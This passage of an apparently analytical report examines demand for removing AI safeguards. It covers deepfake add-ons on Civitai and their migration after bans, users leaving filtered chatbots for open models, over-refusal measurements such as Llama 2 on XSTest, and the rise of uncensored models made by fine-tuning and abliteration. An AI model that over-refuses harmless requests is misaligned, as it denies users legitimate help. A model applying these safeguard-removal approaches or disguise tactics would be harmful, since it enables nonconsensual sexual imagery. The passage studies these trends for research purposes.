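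Their list of the 30 most downloaded add-ons shows more mixed demand. Judging by names and tags, about half, including the most popular (594,000 downloads), correct faults in the pictures, such as malformed hands, missing detail or poor contrast. Six or seven are plainly sexual, including one for nude bodies (363,000 downloads), and most of the rest supply an art style or a type of face. Wagner and Cetinic emphasise the pornographic ones and the frequency of tags such as "sexy" and "female". That emphasis is reasonable, but Civitai's users seem to have wanted better pictures for longer than they have wanted anything else.

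None of the 30 is clearly a model of a named person. Each model of a real person appeals only to people interested in that person, so it never ranks near the top of a list, even though the category as a whole had millions of downloads. A researcher who ranked each safeguard by the most popular single model that removes it would miss this demand.

Some add-ons can also produce sexual images because of how people make them. An adapter learns from pictures with captions, and many makers use a program to write the captions. The most common captioning programs on Civitai learned their vocabulary from an anime site with many explicit labels. Among the popular add-ons whose captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, about half had at least one sexual label. Many makers no doubt wanted those labels, but others may just have used the standard program.

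### Payment companies and new laws

Civitai's suppliers were uneasy well before its payment companies were. Executives at OctoML, which ran the site's image generator, said that some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai and OctoML then announced new restrictions.

Payment processors had more leverage. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that on 23 April 2025, under pressure from processors, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money from the likenesses of real people and made content depicting them harder to find. These changes did not satisfy the card processor, and Civitai had to suspend card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's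 *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could then no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

That month Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a rival hub, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment processors, though Tensor.Art described the restrictions as temporary.

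Civitai had tolerated these models for two and a half years, and their number was growing quickly until the ban. Legal or commercial exposure explains the ban much better than any change in what users wanted. It also explains why the ban was selective. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) counted models whose uploaders openly advertised a use that at least one major hub restricts, most of them sexual. Civitai gained 451 of these in April 2025 and 446 in May. Its users kept making adult models at almost the same rate, whether or not the models followed the new rules.

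The same census gives the closest thing to a ranking of restrictions on image models. By May 2026 Wang and colleagues had found 23,947 such models on eight hubs. About 76% were for sexual content and 38% for copyrighted characters or other intellectual property, with some counted in both groups. Violence, gore and horror made up about 4%, and real people another 4%. Political misinformation, self-harm and illegal drugs each had 20 models or fewer. The researchers searched for up to ten keywords in every category, so the last three aren't rare just because of where they looked. The figure for real people is a poor guide to demand, though, because Civitai had by then deleted tens of thousands of those models and many of the surviving copies had uninformative names.

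The new laws mostly concern images. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to people who post intimate deepfakes and to platforms that host them. Medeiros and colleagues note that it does not cover people who build or share the tools. In Britain, the Online Safety Act at first banned only sharing such images, as Hawkins and colleagues noted in 2025. By June 2026, creating them was also illegal, and Parliament had passed a ban, not yet in force, on distributing the tools, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

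The European Union has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The ban began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, so it is too early to see any effect. It may be harder to apply to an add-on file, which does nothing until somebody loads it into a general-purpose program, than to a website that sells fake nudes.

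Some deepfake makers pay attention to the law, but mainly when deciding where to share. Medeiros and colleagues quote 4chan users who moved their more extreme pictures to private, encrypted groups because they believed US law did not cover them. Another user said that one admired maker avoided ordinary hosting sites "because he is American".

### Whether demand fell or moved

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the May ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had started organising on Discord before the ban to save what they could, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Most were of female celebrities, though two were of Vladimir Putin, whom people may well have wanted to mock. The users gave the files names such as "Test model" and built a separate site that identified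 the files.

Roughly one model in ten reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months. The disguise worked because hubs rely heavily on uploaders' own descriptions, tags and sample pictures to decide what a model is for, a weakness that *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) also identifies. But the disguise also meant that somebody who searched Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have found these copies, and people with only a passing interest may have given up.

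Wang and colleagues found an even faster reaction to the April rules. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced them, an archive site added models from Civitai that made up nearly four-fifths of the census models it gained that month. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish, but automated copying by a few archivists seems more likely, since thousands of developers are unlikely to have all moved on the same day. The archive also lists only models from other hubs, and 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 backup files that the researchers traced. About 12% of the models in the census were still available after their original hub had banned them.

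*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on 4chan, found that almost all the sexual models users shared there came through one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but all of those were still available through other links. About 60% of the shared models were adapters, each for a specific person. The targets had also widened from celebrities to "everyday individuals".

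The evidence that users themselves moved to 4chan is weaker. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other tools rose briefly there in July and August 2025, and they suggest that Civitai's ban may have displaced people. However, their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they include no pre-ban level for comparison.

Paid requests also continued outside Civitai's bounty system. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models across three platforms to a business that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. They do not report how many of those commissions were for models of real people. Another group used deepfake and pornographic models to advertise a service for running fake social-media accounts, so some publishers wanted attention rather than to fill requests.

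Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people in it, but the company has enforced this only in part, even after complaints. When Transformer sent it a list of files in July 2025 for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of them but did not ban the most prolific uploaders. In June 2026 Transformer found one user with more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of public figures, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. None of the add-ons had an age restriction. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

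AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) has the most direct evidence of continuing demand. The nonprofit examined popular Spaces, the small apps that people run on Hugging Face, and set up some of its own to see what visitors asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about three in five of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. These figures describe visitors to image-editing apps, not Hugging Face's users in general, but the site did not advertise itself as pornographic.

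AI Forensics found signs of output checks in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. When its researchers asked the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman, seven of the top nine complied. A week later, the researchers published a prototype that could find such apps automatically, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the lack of checks.

Image editors like these also make the number of real-person add-ons a less useful measure. A user who can upload a photograph of anyone doesn't need a model of that person, and the target no longer has to be famous enough for a stranger to have made one. The number of add-ons could fall while more people make sexual deepfakes. Total demand may have dropped somewhat when Civitai's models disappeared, but no published count of users covers both before and after May 2025. The requests on Hugging Face a year later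 make a large drop seem unlikely.

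## Role-play chatbots: users who left filtered services for open models

Civitai's users had the files for the models they used, so they could alter them, but people who play text games or chat with fictional characters online usually don't have the files. The model and its filter both run on a company's servers, so a user who dislikes the filter can't switch it off. After AI Dungeon added a filter in 2021, and while Character.AI ran one from 2022, some users left for replacements based on open models, and some helped to build them. The open models they chose had never had a safeguard, so these users didn't need to remove one.

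### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure made by Latitude, a startup in Utah. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. When the game launched in December 2019, it ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly. It had over a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and charged for.

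OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021, checked 188,000 of them, and found sexually explicit words in 31%. That figure overstates how often players asked for sexual content, since the model sometimes brought up sex unprompted. But the game started in a "safe mode", so many of these players had presumably turned it off.

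Stories about sex with children prompted the filter, but OpenAI and Latitude differ on who raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found the stories and that it asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players, that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and that it raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then let Latitude choose between writing its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would cut it off, and on 26 April it began testing its own filter without telling the players.

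The filter worked badly, reacting even to an "8-year-old laptop". An automatic system banned some players by mistake, and others lost their accounts over text they hadn't written. Players discovered sexual material about children in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found similar material in OpenAI's underlying model, so the game kept producing such text.

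Within three weeks the game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6. Moderators of an unofficial AI Dungeon forum on Discord closed it for a while so that they could sleep. Players objected to the false alarms and complained that Latitude's staff would read private stories the filter had flagged. Some feared that the restrictions would grow. One player quoted by Utah Business thought almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content but expected the company to extend it arbitrarily. Players who wanted the banned content had good reason to complain about privacy instead, so the public complaints don't show how many players wanted it.

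Latitude gave in on most points. In August 2021 it ended human review and stopped blocking players whose text set off OpenAI's filter. Latitude's own models would answer them instead, according to an announcement quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier. In AI Dungeon's current player guidebook, it promises not to flag or ban players for anything in private single-player games. It still tries to stop the model from writing content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. The software generates several replies to each input, so that if one fails the check, the player can get another.

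Latitude dropped the human review, the bans and the broader filter, but kept the narrow restriction that had started the revolt. Civitai's ban on depictions of minors also survived. User demand can explain why Latitude stopped reading private stories. The company probably kept the narrow restriction more because of what it could lose by dropping it than because of user demand, though many players may also have supported it.

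### NovelAI and KoboldAI

Some players looked for an alternative rather than wait for Latitude to change its mind. A new company, NovelAI, announced a storytelling service based on GPT-Neo, an open model from the volunteer research group EleutherAI. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord forum grew from zero to over 6,000 members within days, before the service had reached an early test version. Joining a forum is free, so this is weaker evidence of demand than a paid bounty on Civitai, but it does show that the demand existed before the product.

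The open model, GPT-Neo, had already come out in March 2021, a month before the filter, but it was a general text generator that most players wouldn't have known how to run. It was also far weaker than GPT-3. Its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Players who switched accepted noticeably worse writing to escape the filter and the human readers.

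NovelAI ran the model on its own servers and charged a subscription, so its customers still had to trust a company. KoboldAI, a free program that also appeared in 2021, let people run open models for stories and text adventures on their own computers, where nobody else could read the results. A later program, KoboldCpp, carried on the name. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, traces KoboldCpp to a volunteer who wanted a more stable version of llama.cpp, a popular tool for running language models at home. People who had left a filtered service therefore needed others to maintain the software the service had provided.

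### Character.AI and Pygmalion

Character.AI opened its chatbot service to the public in September 2022. Users could create characters to talk to, or talk to characters that others had made. A filter blocked replies it classified as sexual. Many users complained about the filter, but they could not modify the model because they had no access to its weights.

In early 2023 a group of volunteers released Pygmalion, an unfiltered model made for this kind of conversation. Its best-known version was a fine-tune of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had published in 2021. The volunteers trained it on about 56 megabytes of dialogue, some written by people and some partly by machines. Some of the dialogue came from chat logs that users of Character.AI, a filtered service, had donated at the volunteers' request.

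The logs had already passed Character.AI's filter, so Pygmalion probably learned more from them about staying in character than about writing sex scenes. It could write those because its base model, GPT-J, had learned from a broad collection of text and nobody had trained it to refuse. The volunteers made GPT-J good enough at conversation to replace Character.AI about four months after the service opened to the public, whereas switching off Stable Diffusion's image filter took days.

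Users' moves from filtered services to open models are easy to miss in a record of removed safeguards. Download counts for base models such as GPT-J don't show how many people came from AI Dungeon or Character.AI. The dates when a service imposed its filter and when a replacement became usable are more useful.

Switching to an open model also tends to remove more safeguards than users wanted removed. A player who left AI Dungeon for an unfiltered open model because of the false alarms also lost the check for sexual content about children. Some later services attracted people who wanted such content. Fortune wrote that the community of Chub AI, a site for uncensored chatbots, seemed to relish role-play about child sexual abuse. The site's founder told the magazine that this left him "disappointed, but unsurprised".

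Most people who liked chatbots didn't go to this trouble. Character.AI kept its filter and continued to grow. Pygmalion is good evidence that some users wanted fewer restrictions badly enough to build a model, but we can't infer much from it about how common that wish was.

### What people use open models for

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how people use open models. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that passed through the open and closed models on OpenRouter over about two years. Staff from OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, wrote the study. Both companies have an interest in presenting the market as large and varied, but the underlying records are better than anything outsiders have.

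OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and replies, from customers who had agreed to this in exchange for a discount, and ran it through Google's text classifier. The classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned it to topics such as role-playing games or programming. OpenRouter ignored labels with a confidence below 0.5. Aubakirova and colleagues, who never saw what users wrote, then merged the topics into broader categories. Role-play includes games, creative dialogue and, in the PDF version of the study, adult content. The web version lists adult content as a separate category, so it isn't entirely clear whether the role-play totals include it.

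By this measure, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open models handled in mid-to-late 2025. Programming came second with 15–20%. For Chinese open models alone, role-play's share was about 33%.

Most role-play isn't obviously sexual. Across open and closed models, the classifier labeled nearly 60% of role-play tokens as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content. The adult share is probably too low, because a role-play program typically begins each prompt with a description of the character and setting, which may fill the 1,000 characters the classifier reads before anything explicit appears. People with embarrassing chats may also have been less willing to share them, although an app's developer often makes that choice instead of its users.

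Role-play makes up a smaller share of closed-model use than of open-model use. In the study's late 2025 figures, closed models handled about 42% of role-play tokens and two-thirds of all tokens, while open models handled the other 58% and one-third. Role-play's share of closed-model traffic was therefore about 0.63 times its share of all traffic, compared with 1.75 times for open models, a nearly threefold difference. If role-play was 52% of open-model use, it was about 19% of closed-model use.

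The gap was recent. In May 2025 closed models had about 70% of role-play, close to their average share of all traffic over the year, so open models were hardly more popular for role-play than they were overall. The filters on AI Dungeon and Character.AI were years old by then, so something else must have drawn role-players to open models during 2025. Better and cheaper open models are the obvious candidates.

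The 52% is also less reliable than the ratio. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used public OpenRouter data from the same year and found that role-play accounted for roughly 15% of all tokens and open models for less than 30%. If open models handled 58% of that role-play, it would make up a little under a third of their use, not 52%. Somewhat different periods and samples may explain the gap.

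Newer data make it unlikely that role-play still accounts for most open-model use on OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that role-play made up 9.7% of classified tokens across all models between May 2025 and October 2026, behind programming, technology and science. If role-play had been 52% of open-model use throughout that period, open models could have had at most 19% of the traffic, even if all role-play had been on open models. They already had about a third in late 2025.

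This doesn't mean that fewer people role-play. OpenRouter's traffic grew to 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, much of it from coding agents. A single programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens of input, far more than a typical chat message, so token counts overstate the number of programmers.

A few apps account for much of the role-play. In 2026, OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* listed Janitor AI, a site for chatting with user-made characters, first with 31.2 billion tokens, half the total for the 18 apps listed. SillyTavern, a program that connects to almost any model, came second with 8.5 billion. If one large site changes the model it recommends, role-players' apparent preferences could shift within a week.

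None of these figures includes models that people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so OpenRouter misses much of their use. The missing use includes most use of uncensored models. Uploaders recommend many of these models for sexual role-play.

### Price, privacy or fewer refusals

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players prefer open models because these are often less restricted. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) looked at the same data and thought the reason was price, since consumers "won't pay enterprise prices for entertainment". Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, and that role-players mostly used models well below the best available. Someone who chats for hours every evening, and resends the whole story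 with each message, has good reason to care about price.

Price doesn't fully explain which models role-play users chose. In the OpenRouter data, Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $0.15 per million tokens, while DeepSeek's open V3 cost $0.39. Yet by Tunguz's reading of the charts, role-play was still 80% of DeepSeek's use in November 2025 and only 25% of Google's. The price comparison is weaker because some companies offered popular open models for free. Openness doesn't fully explain the difference either, since role-play was only 18% of use for Alibaba's open Qwen models.

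OpenRouter offered almost no models with their safeguards removed, so role-players there were mostly not using them. Those who chose DeepSeek generally got the developer's own release, including whatever refusals it had. They may well have liked it partly because it refused less than its competitors, but they hadn't needed anyone to modify it.

Role-players are also slow to leave a model they like. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of role-play took about 29 weeks to halve, compared with nine weeks in programming. People who cared only about price would presumably move whenever a cheaper model appeared. But Zhang and colleagues caution that role-play users often keep adopting a model for most of its first year, which makes the later decline look slower than it is. A fondness for a model's writing style would explain the figures just as well as a dislike of refusals would.

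Privacy is a better explanation for people who run models at home than for OpenRouter's customers, who send their stories to at least one outside company. Lee and colleagues read 134 posts and 2,270 comments written on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. Members wanted privacy, control over their software, low running costs and models without "paternalistic" filters. They used uncensored models for horror stories as well as erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues didn't count how many people gave each reason, and people usually had several.

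The forum's members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Local models are cheap for people who already own the hardware, so a gamer with a powerful graphics card could reasonably reach a different conclusion from someone who would have to buy one.

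The older cases separate these motives better than the 2025 figures do. Character.AI was free when volunteers built Pygmalion, so they can't have done it to save money, and people who donated their private chats evidently didn't put privacy first. They accepted a weaker model, most plausibly to escape the filter. AI Dungeon introduced its filter and human review together, so the motives there are harder to separate. People probably built the first substitutes mainly to get fewer refusals, while price mattered more to the much larger group that moved to open models in 2025.

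If closed services relaxed their rules, the number of role-players who returned could show how many had left because of those rules. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adult users of ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that Altman, the company's chief executive, defended the plan against critics, including the investor Mark Cuban. If role-players returned to a more expensive model after such a change, that would be good evidence that refusals had driven them away. If they stayed with DeepSeek, price or habit would be the more likely explanation.

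## General refusals in language models: from hand-made fine-tunes to automated removal

People who left AI Dungeon and Character.AI for GPT-Neo and GPT-J got models that nobody had trained to refuse. From 2023, many popular open chat models refused some requests, so users who disliked this had to alter the model or find a version someone else had altered. At first, altering a model meant preparing training data and renting powerful machines for about a day. By the end of 2025, a program could do it in minutes, and people were publishing uncensored models several times as fast as before. It is less clear whether users wanted all these models or people made so many because it had become easy.

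### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Many open chat models of early 2023 learned to refuse requests from ChatGPT's answers. Their makers took a base model, such as Meta's LLaMA, and trained it on questions and answers collected from ChatGPT, some of which included refusals. In one example from the training data of WizardLM, a popular model of the time, the user asks for help hiding a message in a list of quotes about success, as part of an imaginary spy story, and the reply declines to assist with espionage.

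Eric Hartford's 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models* describes how he deleted the refusals, and any answers he considered biased, from WizardLM's training data and then repeated the original training on what was left. Somebody else had already tried this with Vicuna, another chat model, and Hartford adapted their script.

Hartford gave four reasons for making such models. He wrote that American popular culture isn't the only culture, and that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each deserve their own model. Second, he argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and satisfying curiosity about how a bomb works. Third, he believed a program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and car do. Finally, he argued that anyone who wants to give a model different values needs to start from one without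 OpenAI's.

He thought it "unarguably a good thing" for a chatbot that anyone can use on the web to resist dangerous questions, and he noted that refusals protect the company politically and legally. But he objected to having the same rules on a machine he owned.

Only the second of these reasons depends on what users ask for. The argument from ownership applies to every refusal, including ones no user has ever met, so somebody who accepts it will remove them all without waiting for complaints. In the comments under the post, one reader asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer automatically, and whether he would just be substituting his own bias. Another thought the whole argument was an excuse for erotic role-play.

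Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, later received a grant from Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media reported that the firm wanted to let open-source developers work "without the pressure to generate financial returns". The grant shows that a wealthy backer thought the work worthwhile, but it also makes his later models weaker evidence of what users would have paid for.

### Llama 2 and over-refusal

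Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The standard example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was an extreme case. On *XSTest* (2023), a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, it refused 38% outright and another 21.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright, mostly questions about the privacy of fictional characters.

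*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) gives examples of Llama 2 refusing to complete ordinary sentences. When asked to complete a sentence about why a man called DeAngelo didn't like living in the US, the smallest version refused and mentioned an invented "decision to live outside of the United States to avoid prosecution". The largest version refused to suggest an activity that a parent might have signed their children up for.

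A Mistral model fully refused only two of the 250 questions (0.8%) in *XSTest*. The rate rose to 9.6% when the testers added a system prompt telling the model to behave safely. People who run the model themselves can leave that prompt out, so Mistral's users could avoid most over-refusal without modifying anything. They therefore had less reason than Llama 2's users to look for an altered version.

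People were already releasing uncensored models before the complaints about Llama 2. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models began to grow in April 2023, three months before Llama 2 came out, and rose from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj dates the first acceleration to the summer of Llama 2's release. But Llama 2 also performed well and had a fairly permissive licence, so people had reasons to build on it unrelated to refusals.

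### What users do after a refusal

Forum complaints came from people who cared enough to write, but there is also evidence about ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, an answer normally won 36% of the time, while a refusal on ethical grounds won 8% of the time. These figures come from Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes, cited by Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*. They are not adjusted for differences between the questions that models refused and the ones they answered.

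Kireyev's own study estimates how much a refusal lowered the chance that the users who received one would send another message. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question for one user and refuse it for another. Kireyev took conversation logs from 15 models and compared refused requests with answered ones that had similar wording and a similar risk score from OpenAI's moderation system. The study leaves out requests with a risk score of almost zero, so it covers few plainly innocent questions like those in *XSTest*.

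Four of the models appeared in two sets of logs, giving 19 combinations of model and users, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. For Koala, an early open chat model, adjusting for differences between the requests shrank the gap from 21 points to 3. An unmeasured difference could still distort the results, though in six of the 13 cases it would have to change the odds of a refusal more than threefold to overturn them.

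Llama 2 refused risky requests too often and too predictably to be measured. The version in Kireyev's data refused 68% of them and answered too few similar ones for comparison.

In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used jailbreaking tactics, compared with 5% of messages that followed an answer. Users who persist seem more likely to look for an uncensored model than those who leave, although Kireyev didn't follow anyone beyond a single conversation. The logs also came from free research services that attracted enthusiasts and testers.

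Two experiments support the view that users dislike refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), with about 480 participants, found that people reacted worst to a flat refusal and least badly to a partial answer. How the model responded also affected their view of what was ethically appropriate far more than the intent behind the question did. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An explanation made a refusal more acceptable only when refusals were rare. Those refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, so part of what people dislike may be getting no answer.

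### Whether newer models refuse less

Newer models do much better on the old tests. The closed models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless questions in *XSTest*. Among open models, a small version of Llama 3.1 answered 85% of them, according to figures in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). This is a clear improvement on Llama 2, although differences in model size and scoring make the comparison rough.

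Over-refusal hasn't disappeared. The same closed models refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts designed to be harder. *RefusalBench* (2026) found three models that refused more than half of its legitimate requests about biological research. The trend also varies by developer. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused much less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more.

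Many of the remaining refusals in closed services come from outside the chat model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that a separate classifier accounted for about 74% of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on one difficult set of harmless prompts. A company can require such a classifier only where it runs the model itself, so people who run an open model at home deal mainly with refusals trained into the weights.

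The number of new uncensored models grew even as ordinary models refused less, which suggests that irritation with over-refusal was not the main reason for making them. More people were using open models by then, and some wanted answers that even a well-calibrated model would refuse, but changes in the tools match the timing of the growth better.

### Abliteration and its automation

Retraining a model in Hartford's way required suitable data and a fair amount of computing power. In 2024 researchers traced refusals on many subjects largely to a single direction in a model's internal representations, and hobbyists soon turned this finding into scripts for abliteration. Lin and colleagues identified 548 models made this way by July 2025. The makers of 180 of these models named the script they had used, and between them they had used only six.

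Abliteration spread because it took less work than fine-tuning, not because it was more effective. In tests by Lin and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it by a similar amount, from 13% to 68%. According to Michigan Public, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, when they outnumbered models uncensored by other means.

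Most of that growth followed an automated tool from late 2025, which reduced the job to a couple of typed instructions. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. People published an average of 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

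The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If its 132 models were 55.5% of November's output, about 106 others were made by different or unidentified methods, which is more than the earlier average of 89 for all methods together. Some of those 106 may also have been made with the tool, since the survey found no indication of the method used for 21% of the originals. The earlier average also includes the slow months at the start of 2024, which lower it.

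A steady supply of new models to modify also matters. In the summer of 2025, before the tool existed, Sokhansanj noticed that growth in uncensored models was slowing and attributed this to fewer notable releases by developers. User demand for uncensored models had presumably not fallen.

The developer of the automated tool gave Michigan Public political reasons for it. He objected that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate", and feared that unrestricted models would otherwise be available only to the powerful. He was also working to keep the tool available if hubs took abliterated models down. Like Hartford's argument from ownership, these are reasons to remove refusals in general, regardless of which ones users complain about.

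No well-known open model seems hard enough to modify to stop a determined person. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular and could defeat the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The automated removal tool mainly changed how many people were willing to make the effort. About half of its users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

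### Three counts of uncensored models

Three research groups have tried to count uncensored language models on Hugging Face. Their totals look inconsistent, mostly because they counted different things.

| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| How they found models | Keyword searches, then a neural network that used descriptions and ancestry | Keyword searches, then rules to exclude other kinds of model | Keyword searches and the full output of 15 known producers, sorted by GPT-5 |
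| Total | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Harmful requests answered | 69% by uncensored models, 23% by ordinary ones | 80.0% by modified models, 19.2% by unmodified ones | No test of its own |

The two groups differed first in how they treated compressed copies. Lin and colleagues included these copies, which make up about three-quarters of their total. The remaining count of roughly 2,950 models is much closer to the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs survey than the two headline figures are to each other. The groups covered different years, so even this agreement is partly luck.

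Lin and colleagues' count of uncensored models also includes base models, which never had a safeguard to remove, and two chat models that Mistral released itself, with 22.5 million downloads. These unmodified models account for at least 40% of the downloads on their list. Compressed copies of them would also count as uncensored, which probably inflates the number of copies.

Sokhansanj tracked only 43 million downloads, about as many as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary model, had by itself. Because his search terms included "roleplay", his list may also include models trained to play characters without changing their refusals, such as a Llama 3 role-play model that still declines to write a sex scene.

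The 10a Labs survey has the clearest definition because it depends on whether somebody intentionally altered the model's safety behaviour. But a language model applied that definition, and nobody checked its answers. The survey also missed everything before 2024, including Hartford's first models. Because it included every upload by 15 producers the researchers already knew about, it may overstate those producers' share of the total.

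The refusal tests are harder to reconcile. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, the largest and most recent from each family, on 50 prompts and counted partial answers as compliance. Lin and colleagues drew 12 uncensored models at random for each of four production methods and added the models these came from, for a total of 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. They counted any reply containing a stock refusal phrase as a refusal, even if the model went on to answer. These choices would raise Sokhansanj's compliance rate and lower theirs. Both studies found a large difference between modified and ordinary models, but also that the modified ones still refuse fairly often.

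### Purposes and copies

Lin and colleagues also searched uploaders' descriptions for each model's purposes, and a model could appear in several groups. General uncensored content was the most common, with 5,056 models, followed by sexual role-play with 3,446. Other sexual content and sexual storytelling had about 2,400 each. Violent content had 832, unrestricted coding 807, hacking 413, medical questions 390 and hateful speech 238.

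A general description may mean that the maker objected to refusals on principle, or that nobody had a specific use in mind. Copies complicate the ranking further because they usually keep the original's description, so a model with ten compressed versions counts about eleven times. If redistributors choose what to copy with users in mind, the list may be a better guide to what people wanted to run than a list of originals.

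Only some redistributors of uncensored models respond to user demand. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies in the 10a Labs survey. The largest takes requests, so users influence what it produces. The third-largest had converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, so its 364 uncensored ones are little evidence of what anyone wanted. Producers and redistributors are mostly different people, as only 24% of producers also make copies.

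Commercial websites give somewhat better evidence. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 71% of the sites charged through subscriptions or credits, so at least some operators expected people to pay. But the researchers searched partly in two directories of adult chatbots, so role-play's lead is larger than it would be in a neutral sample.

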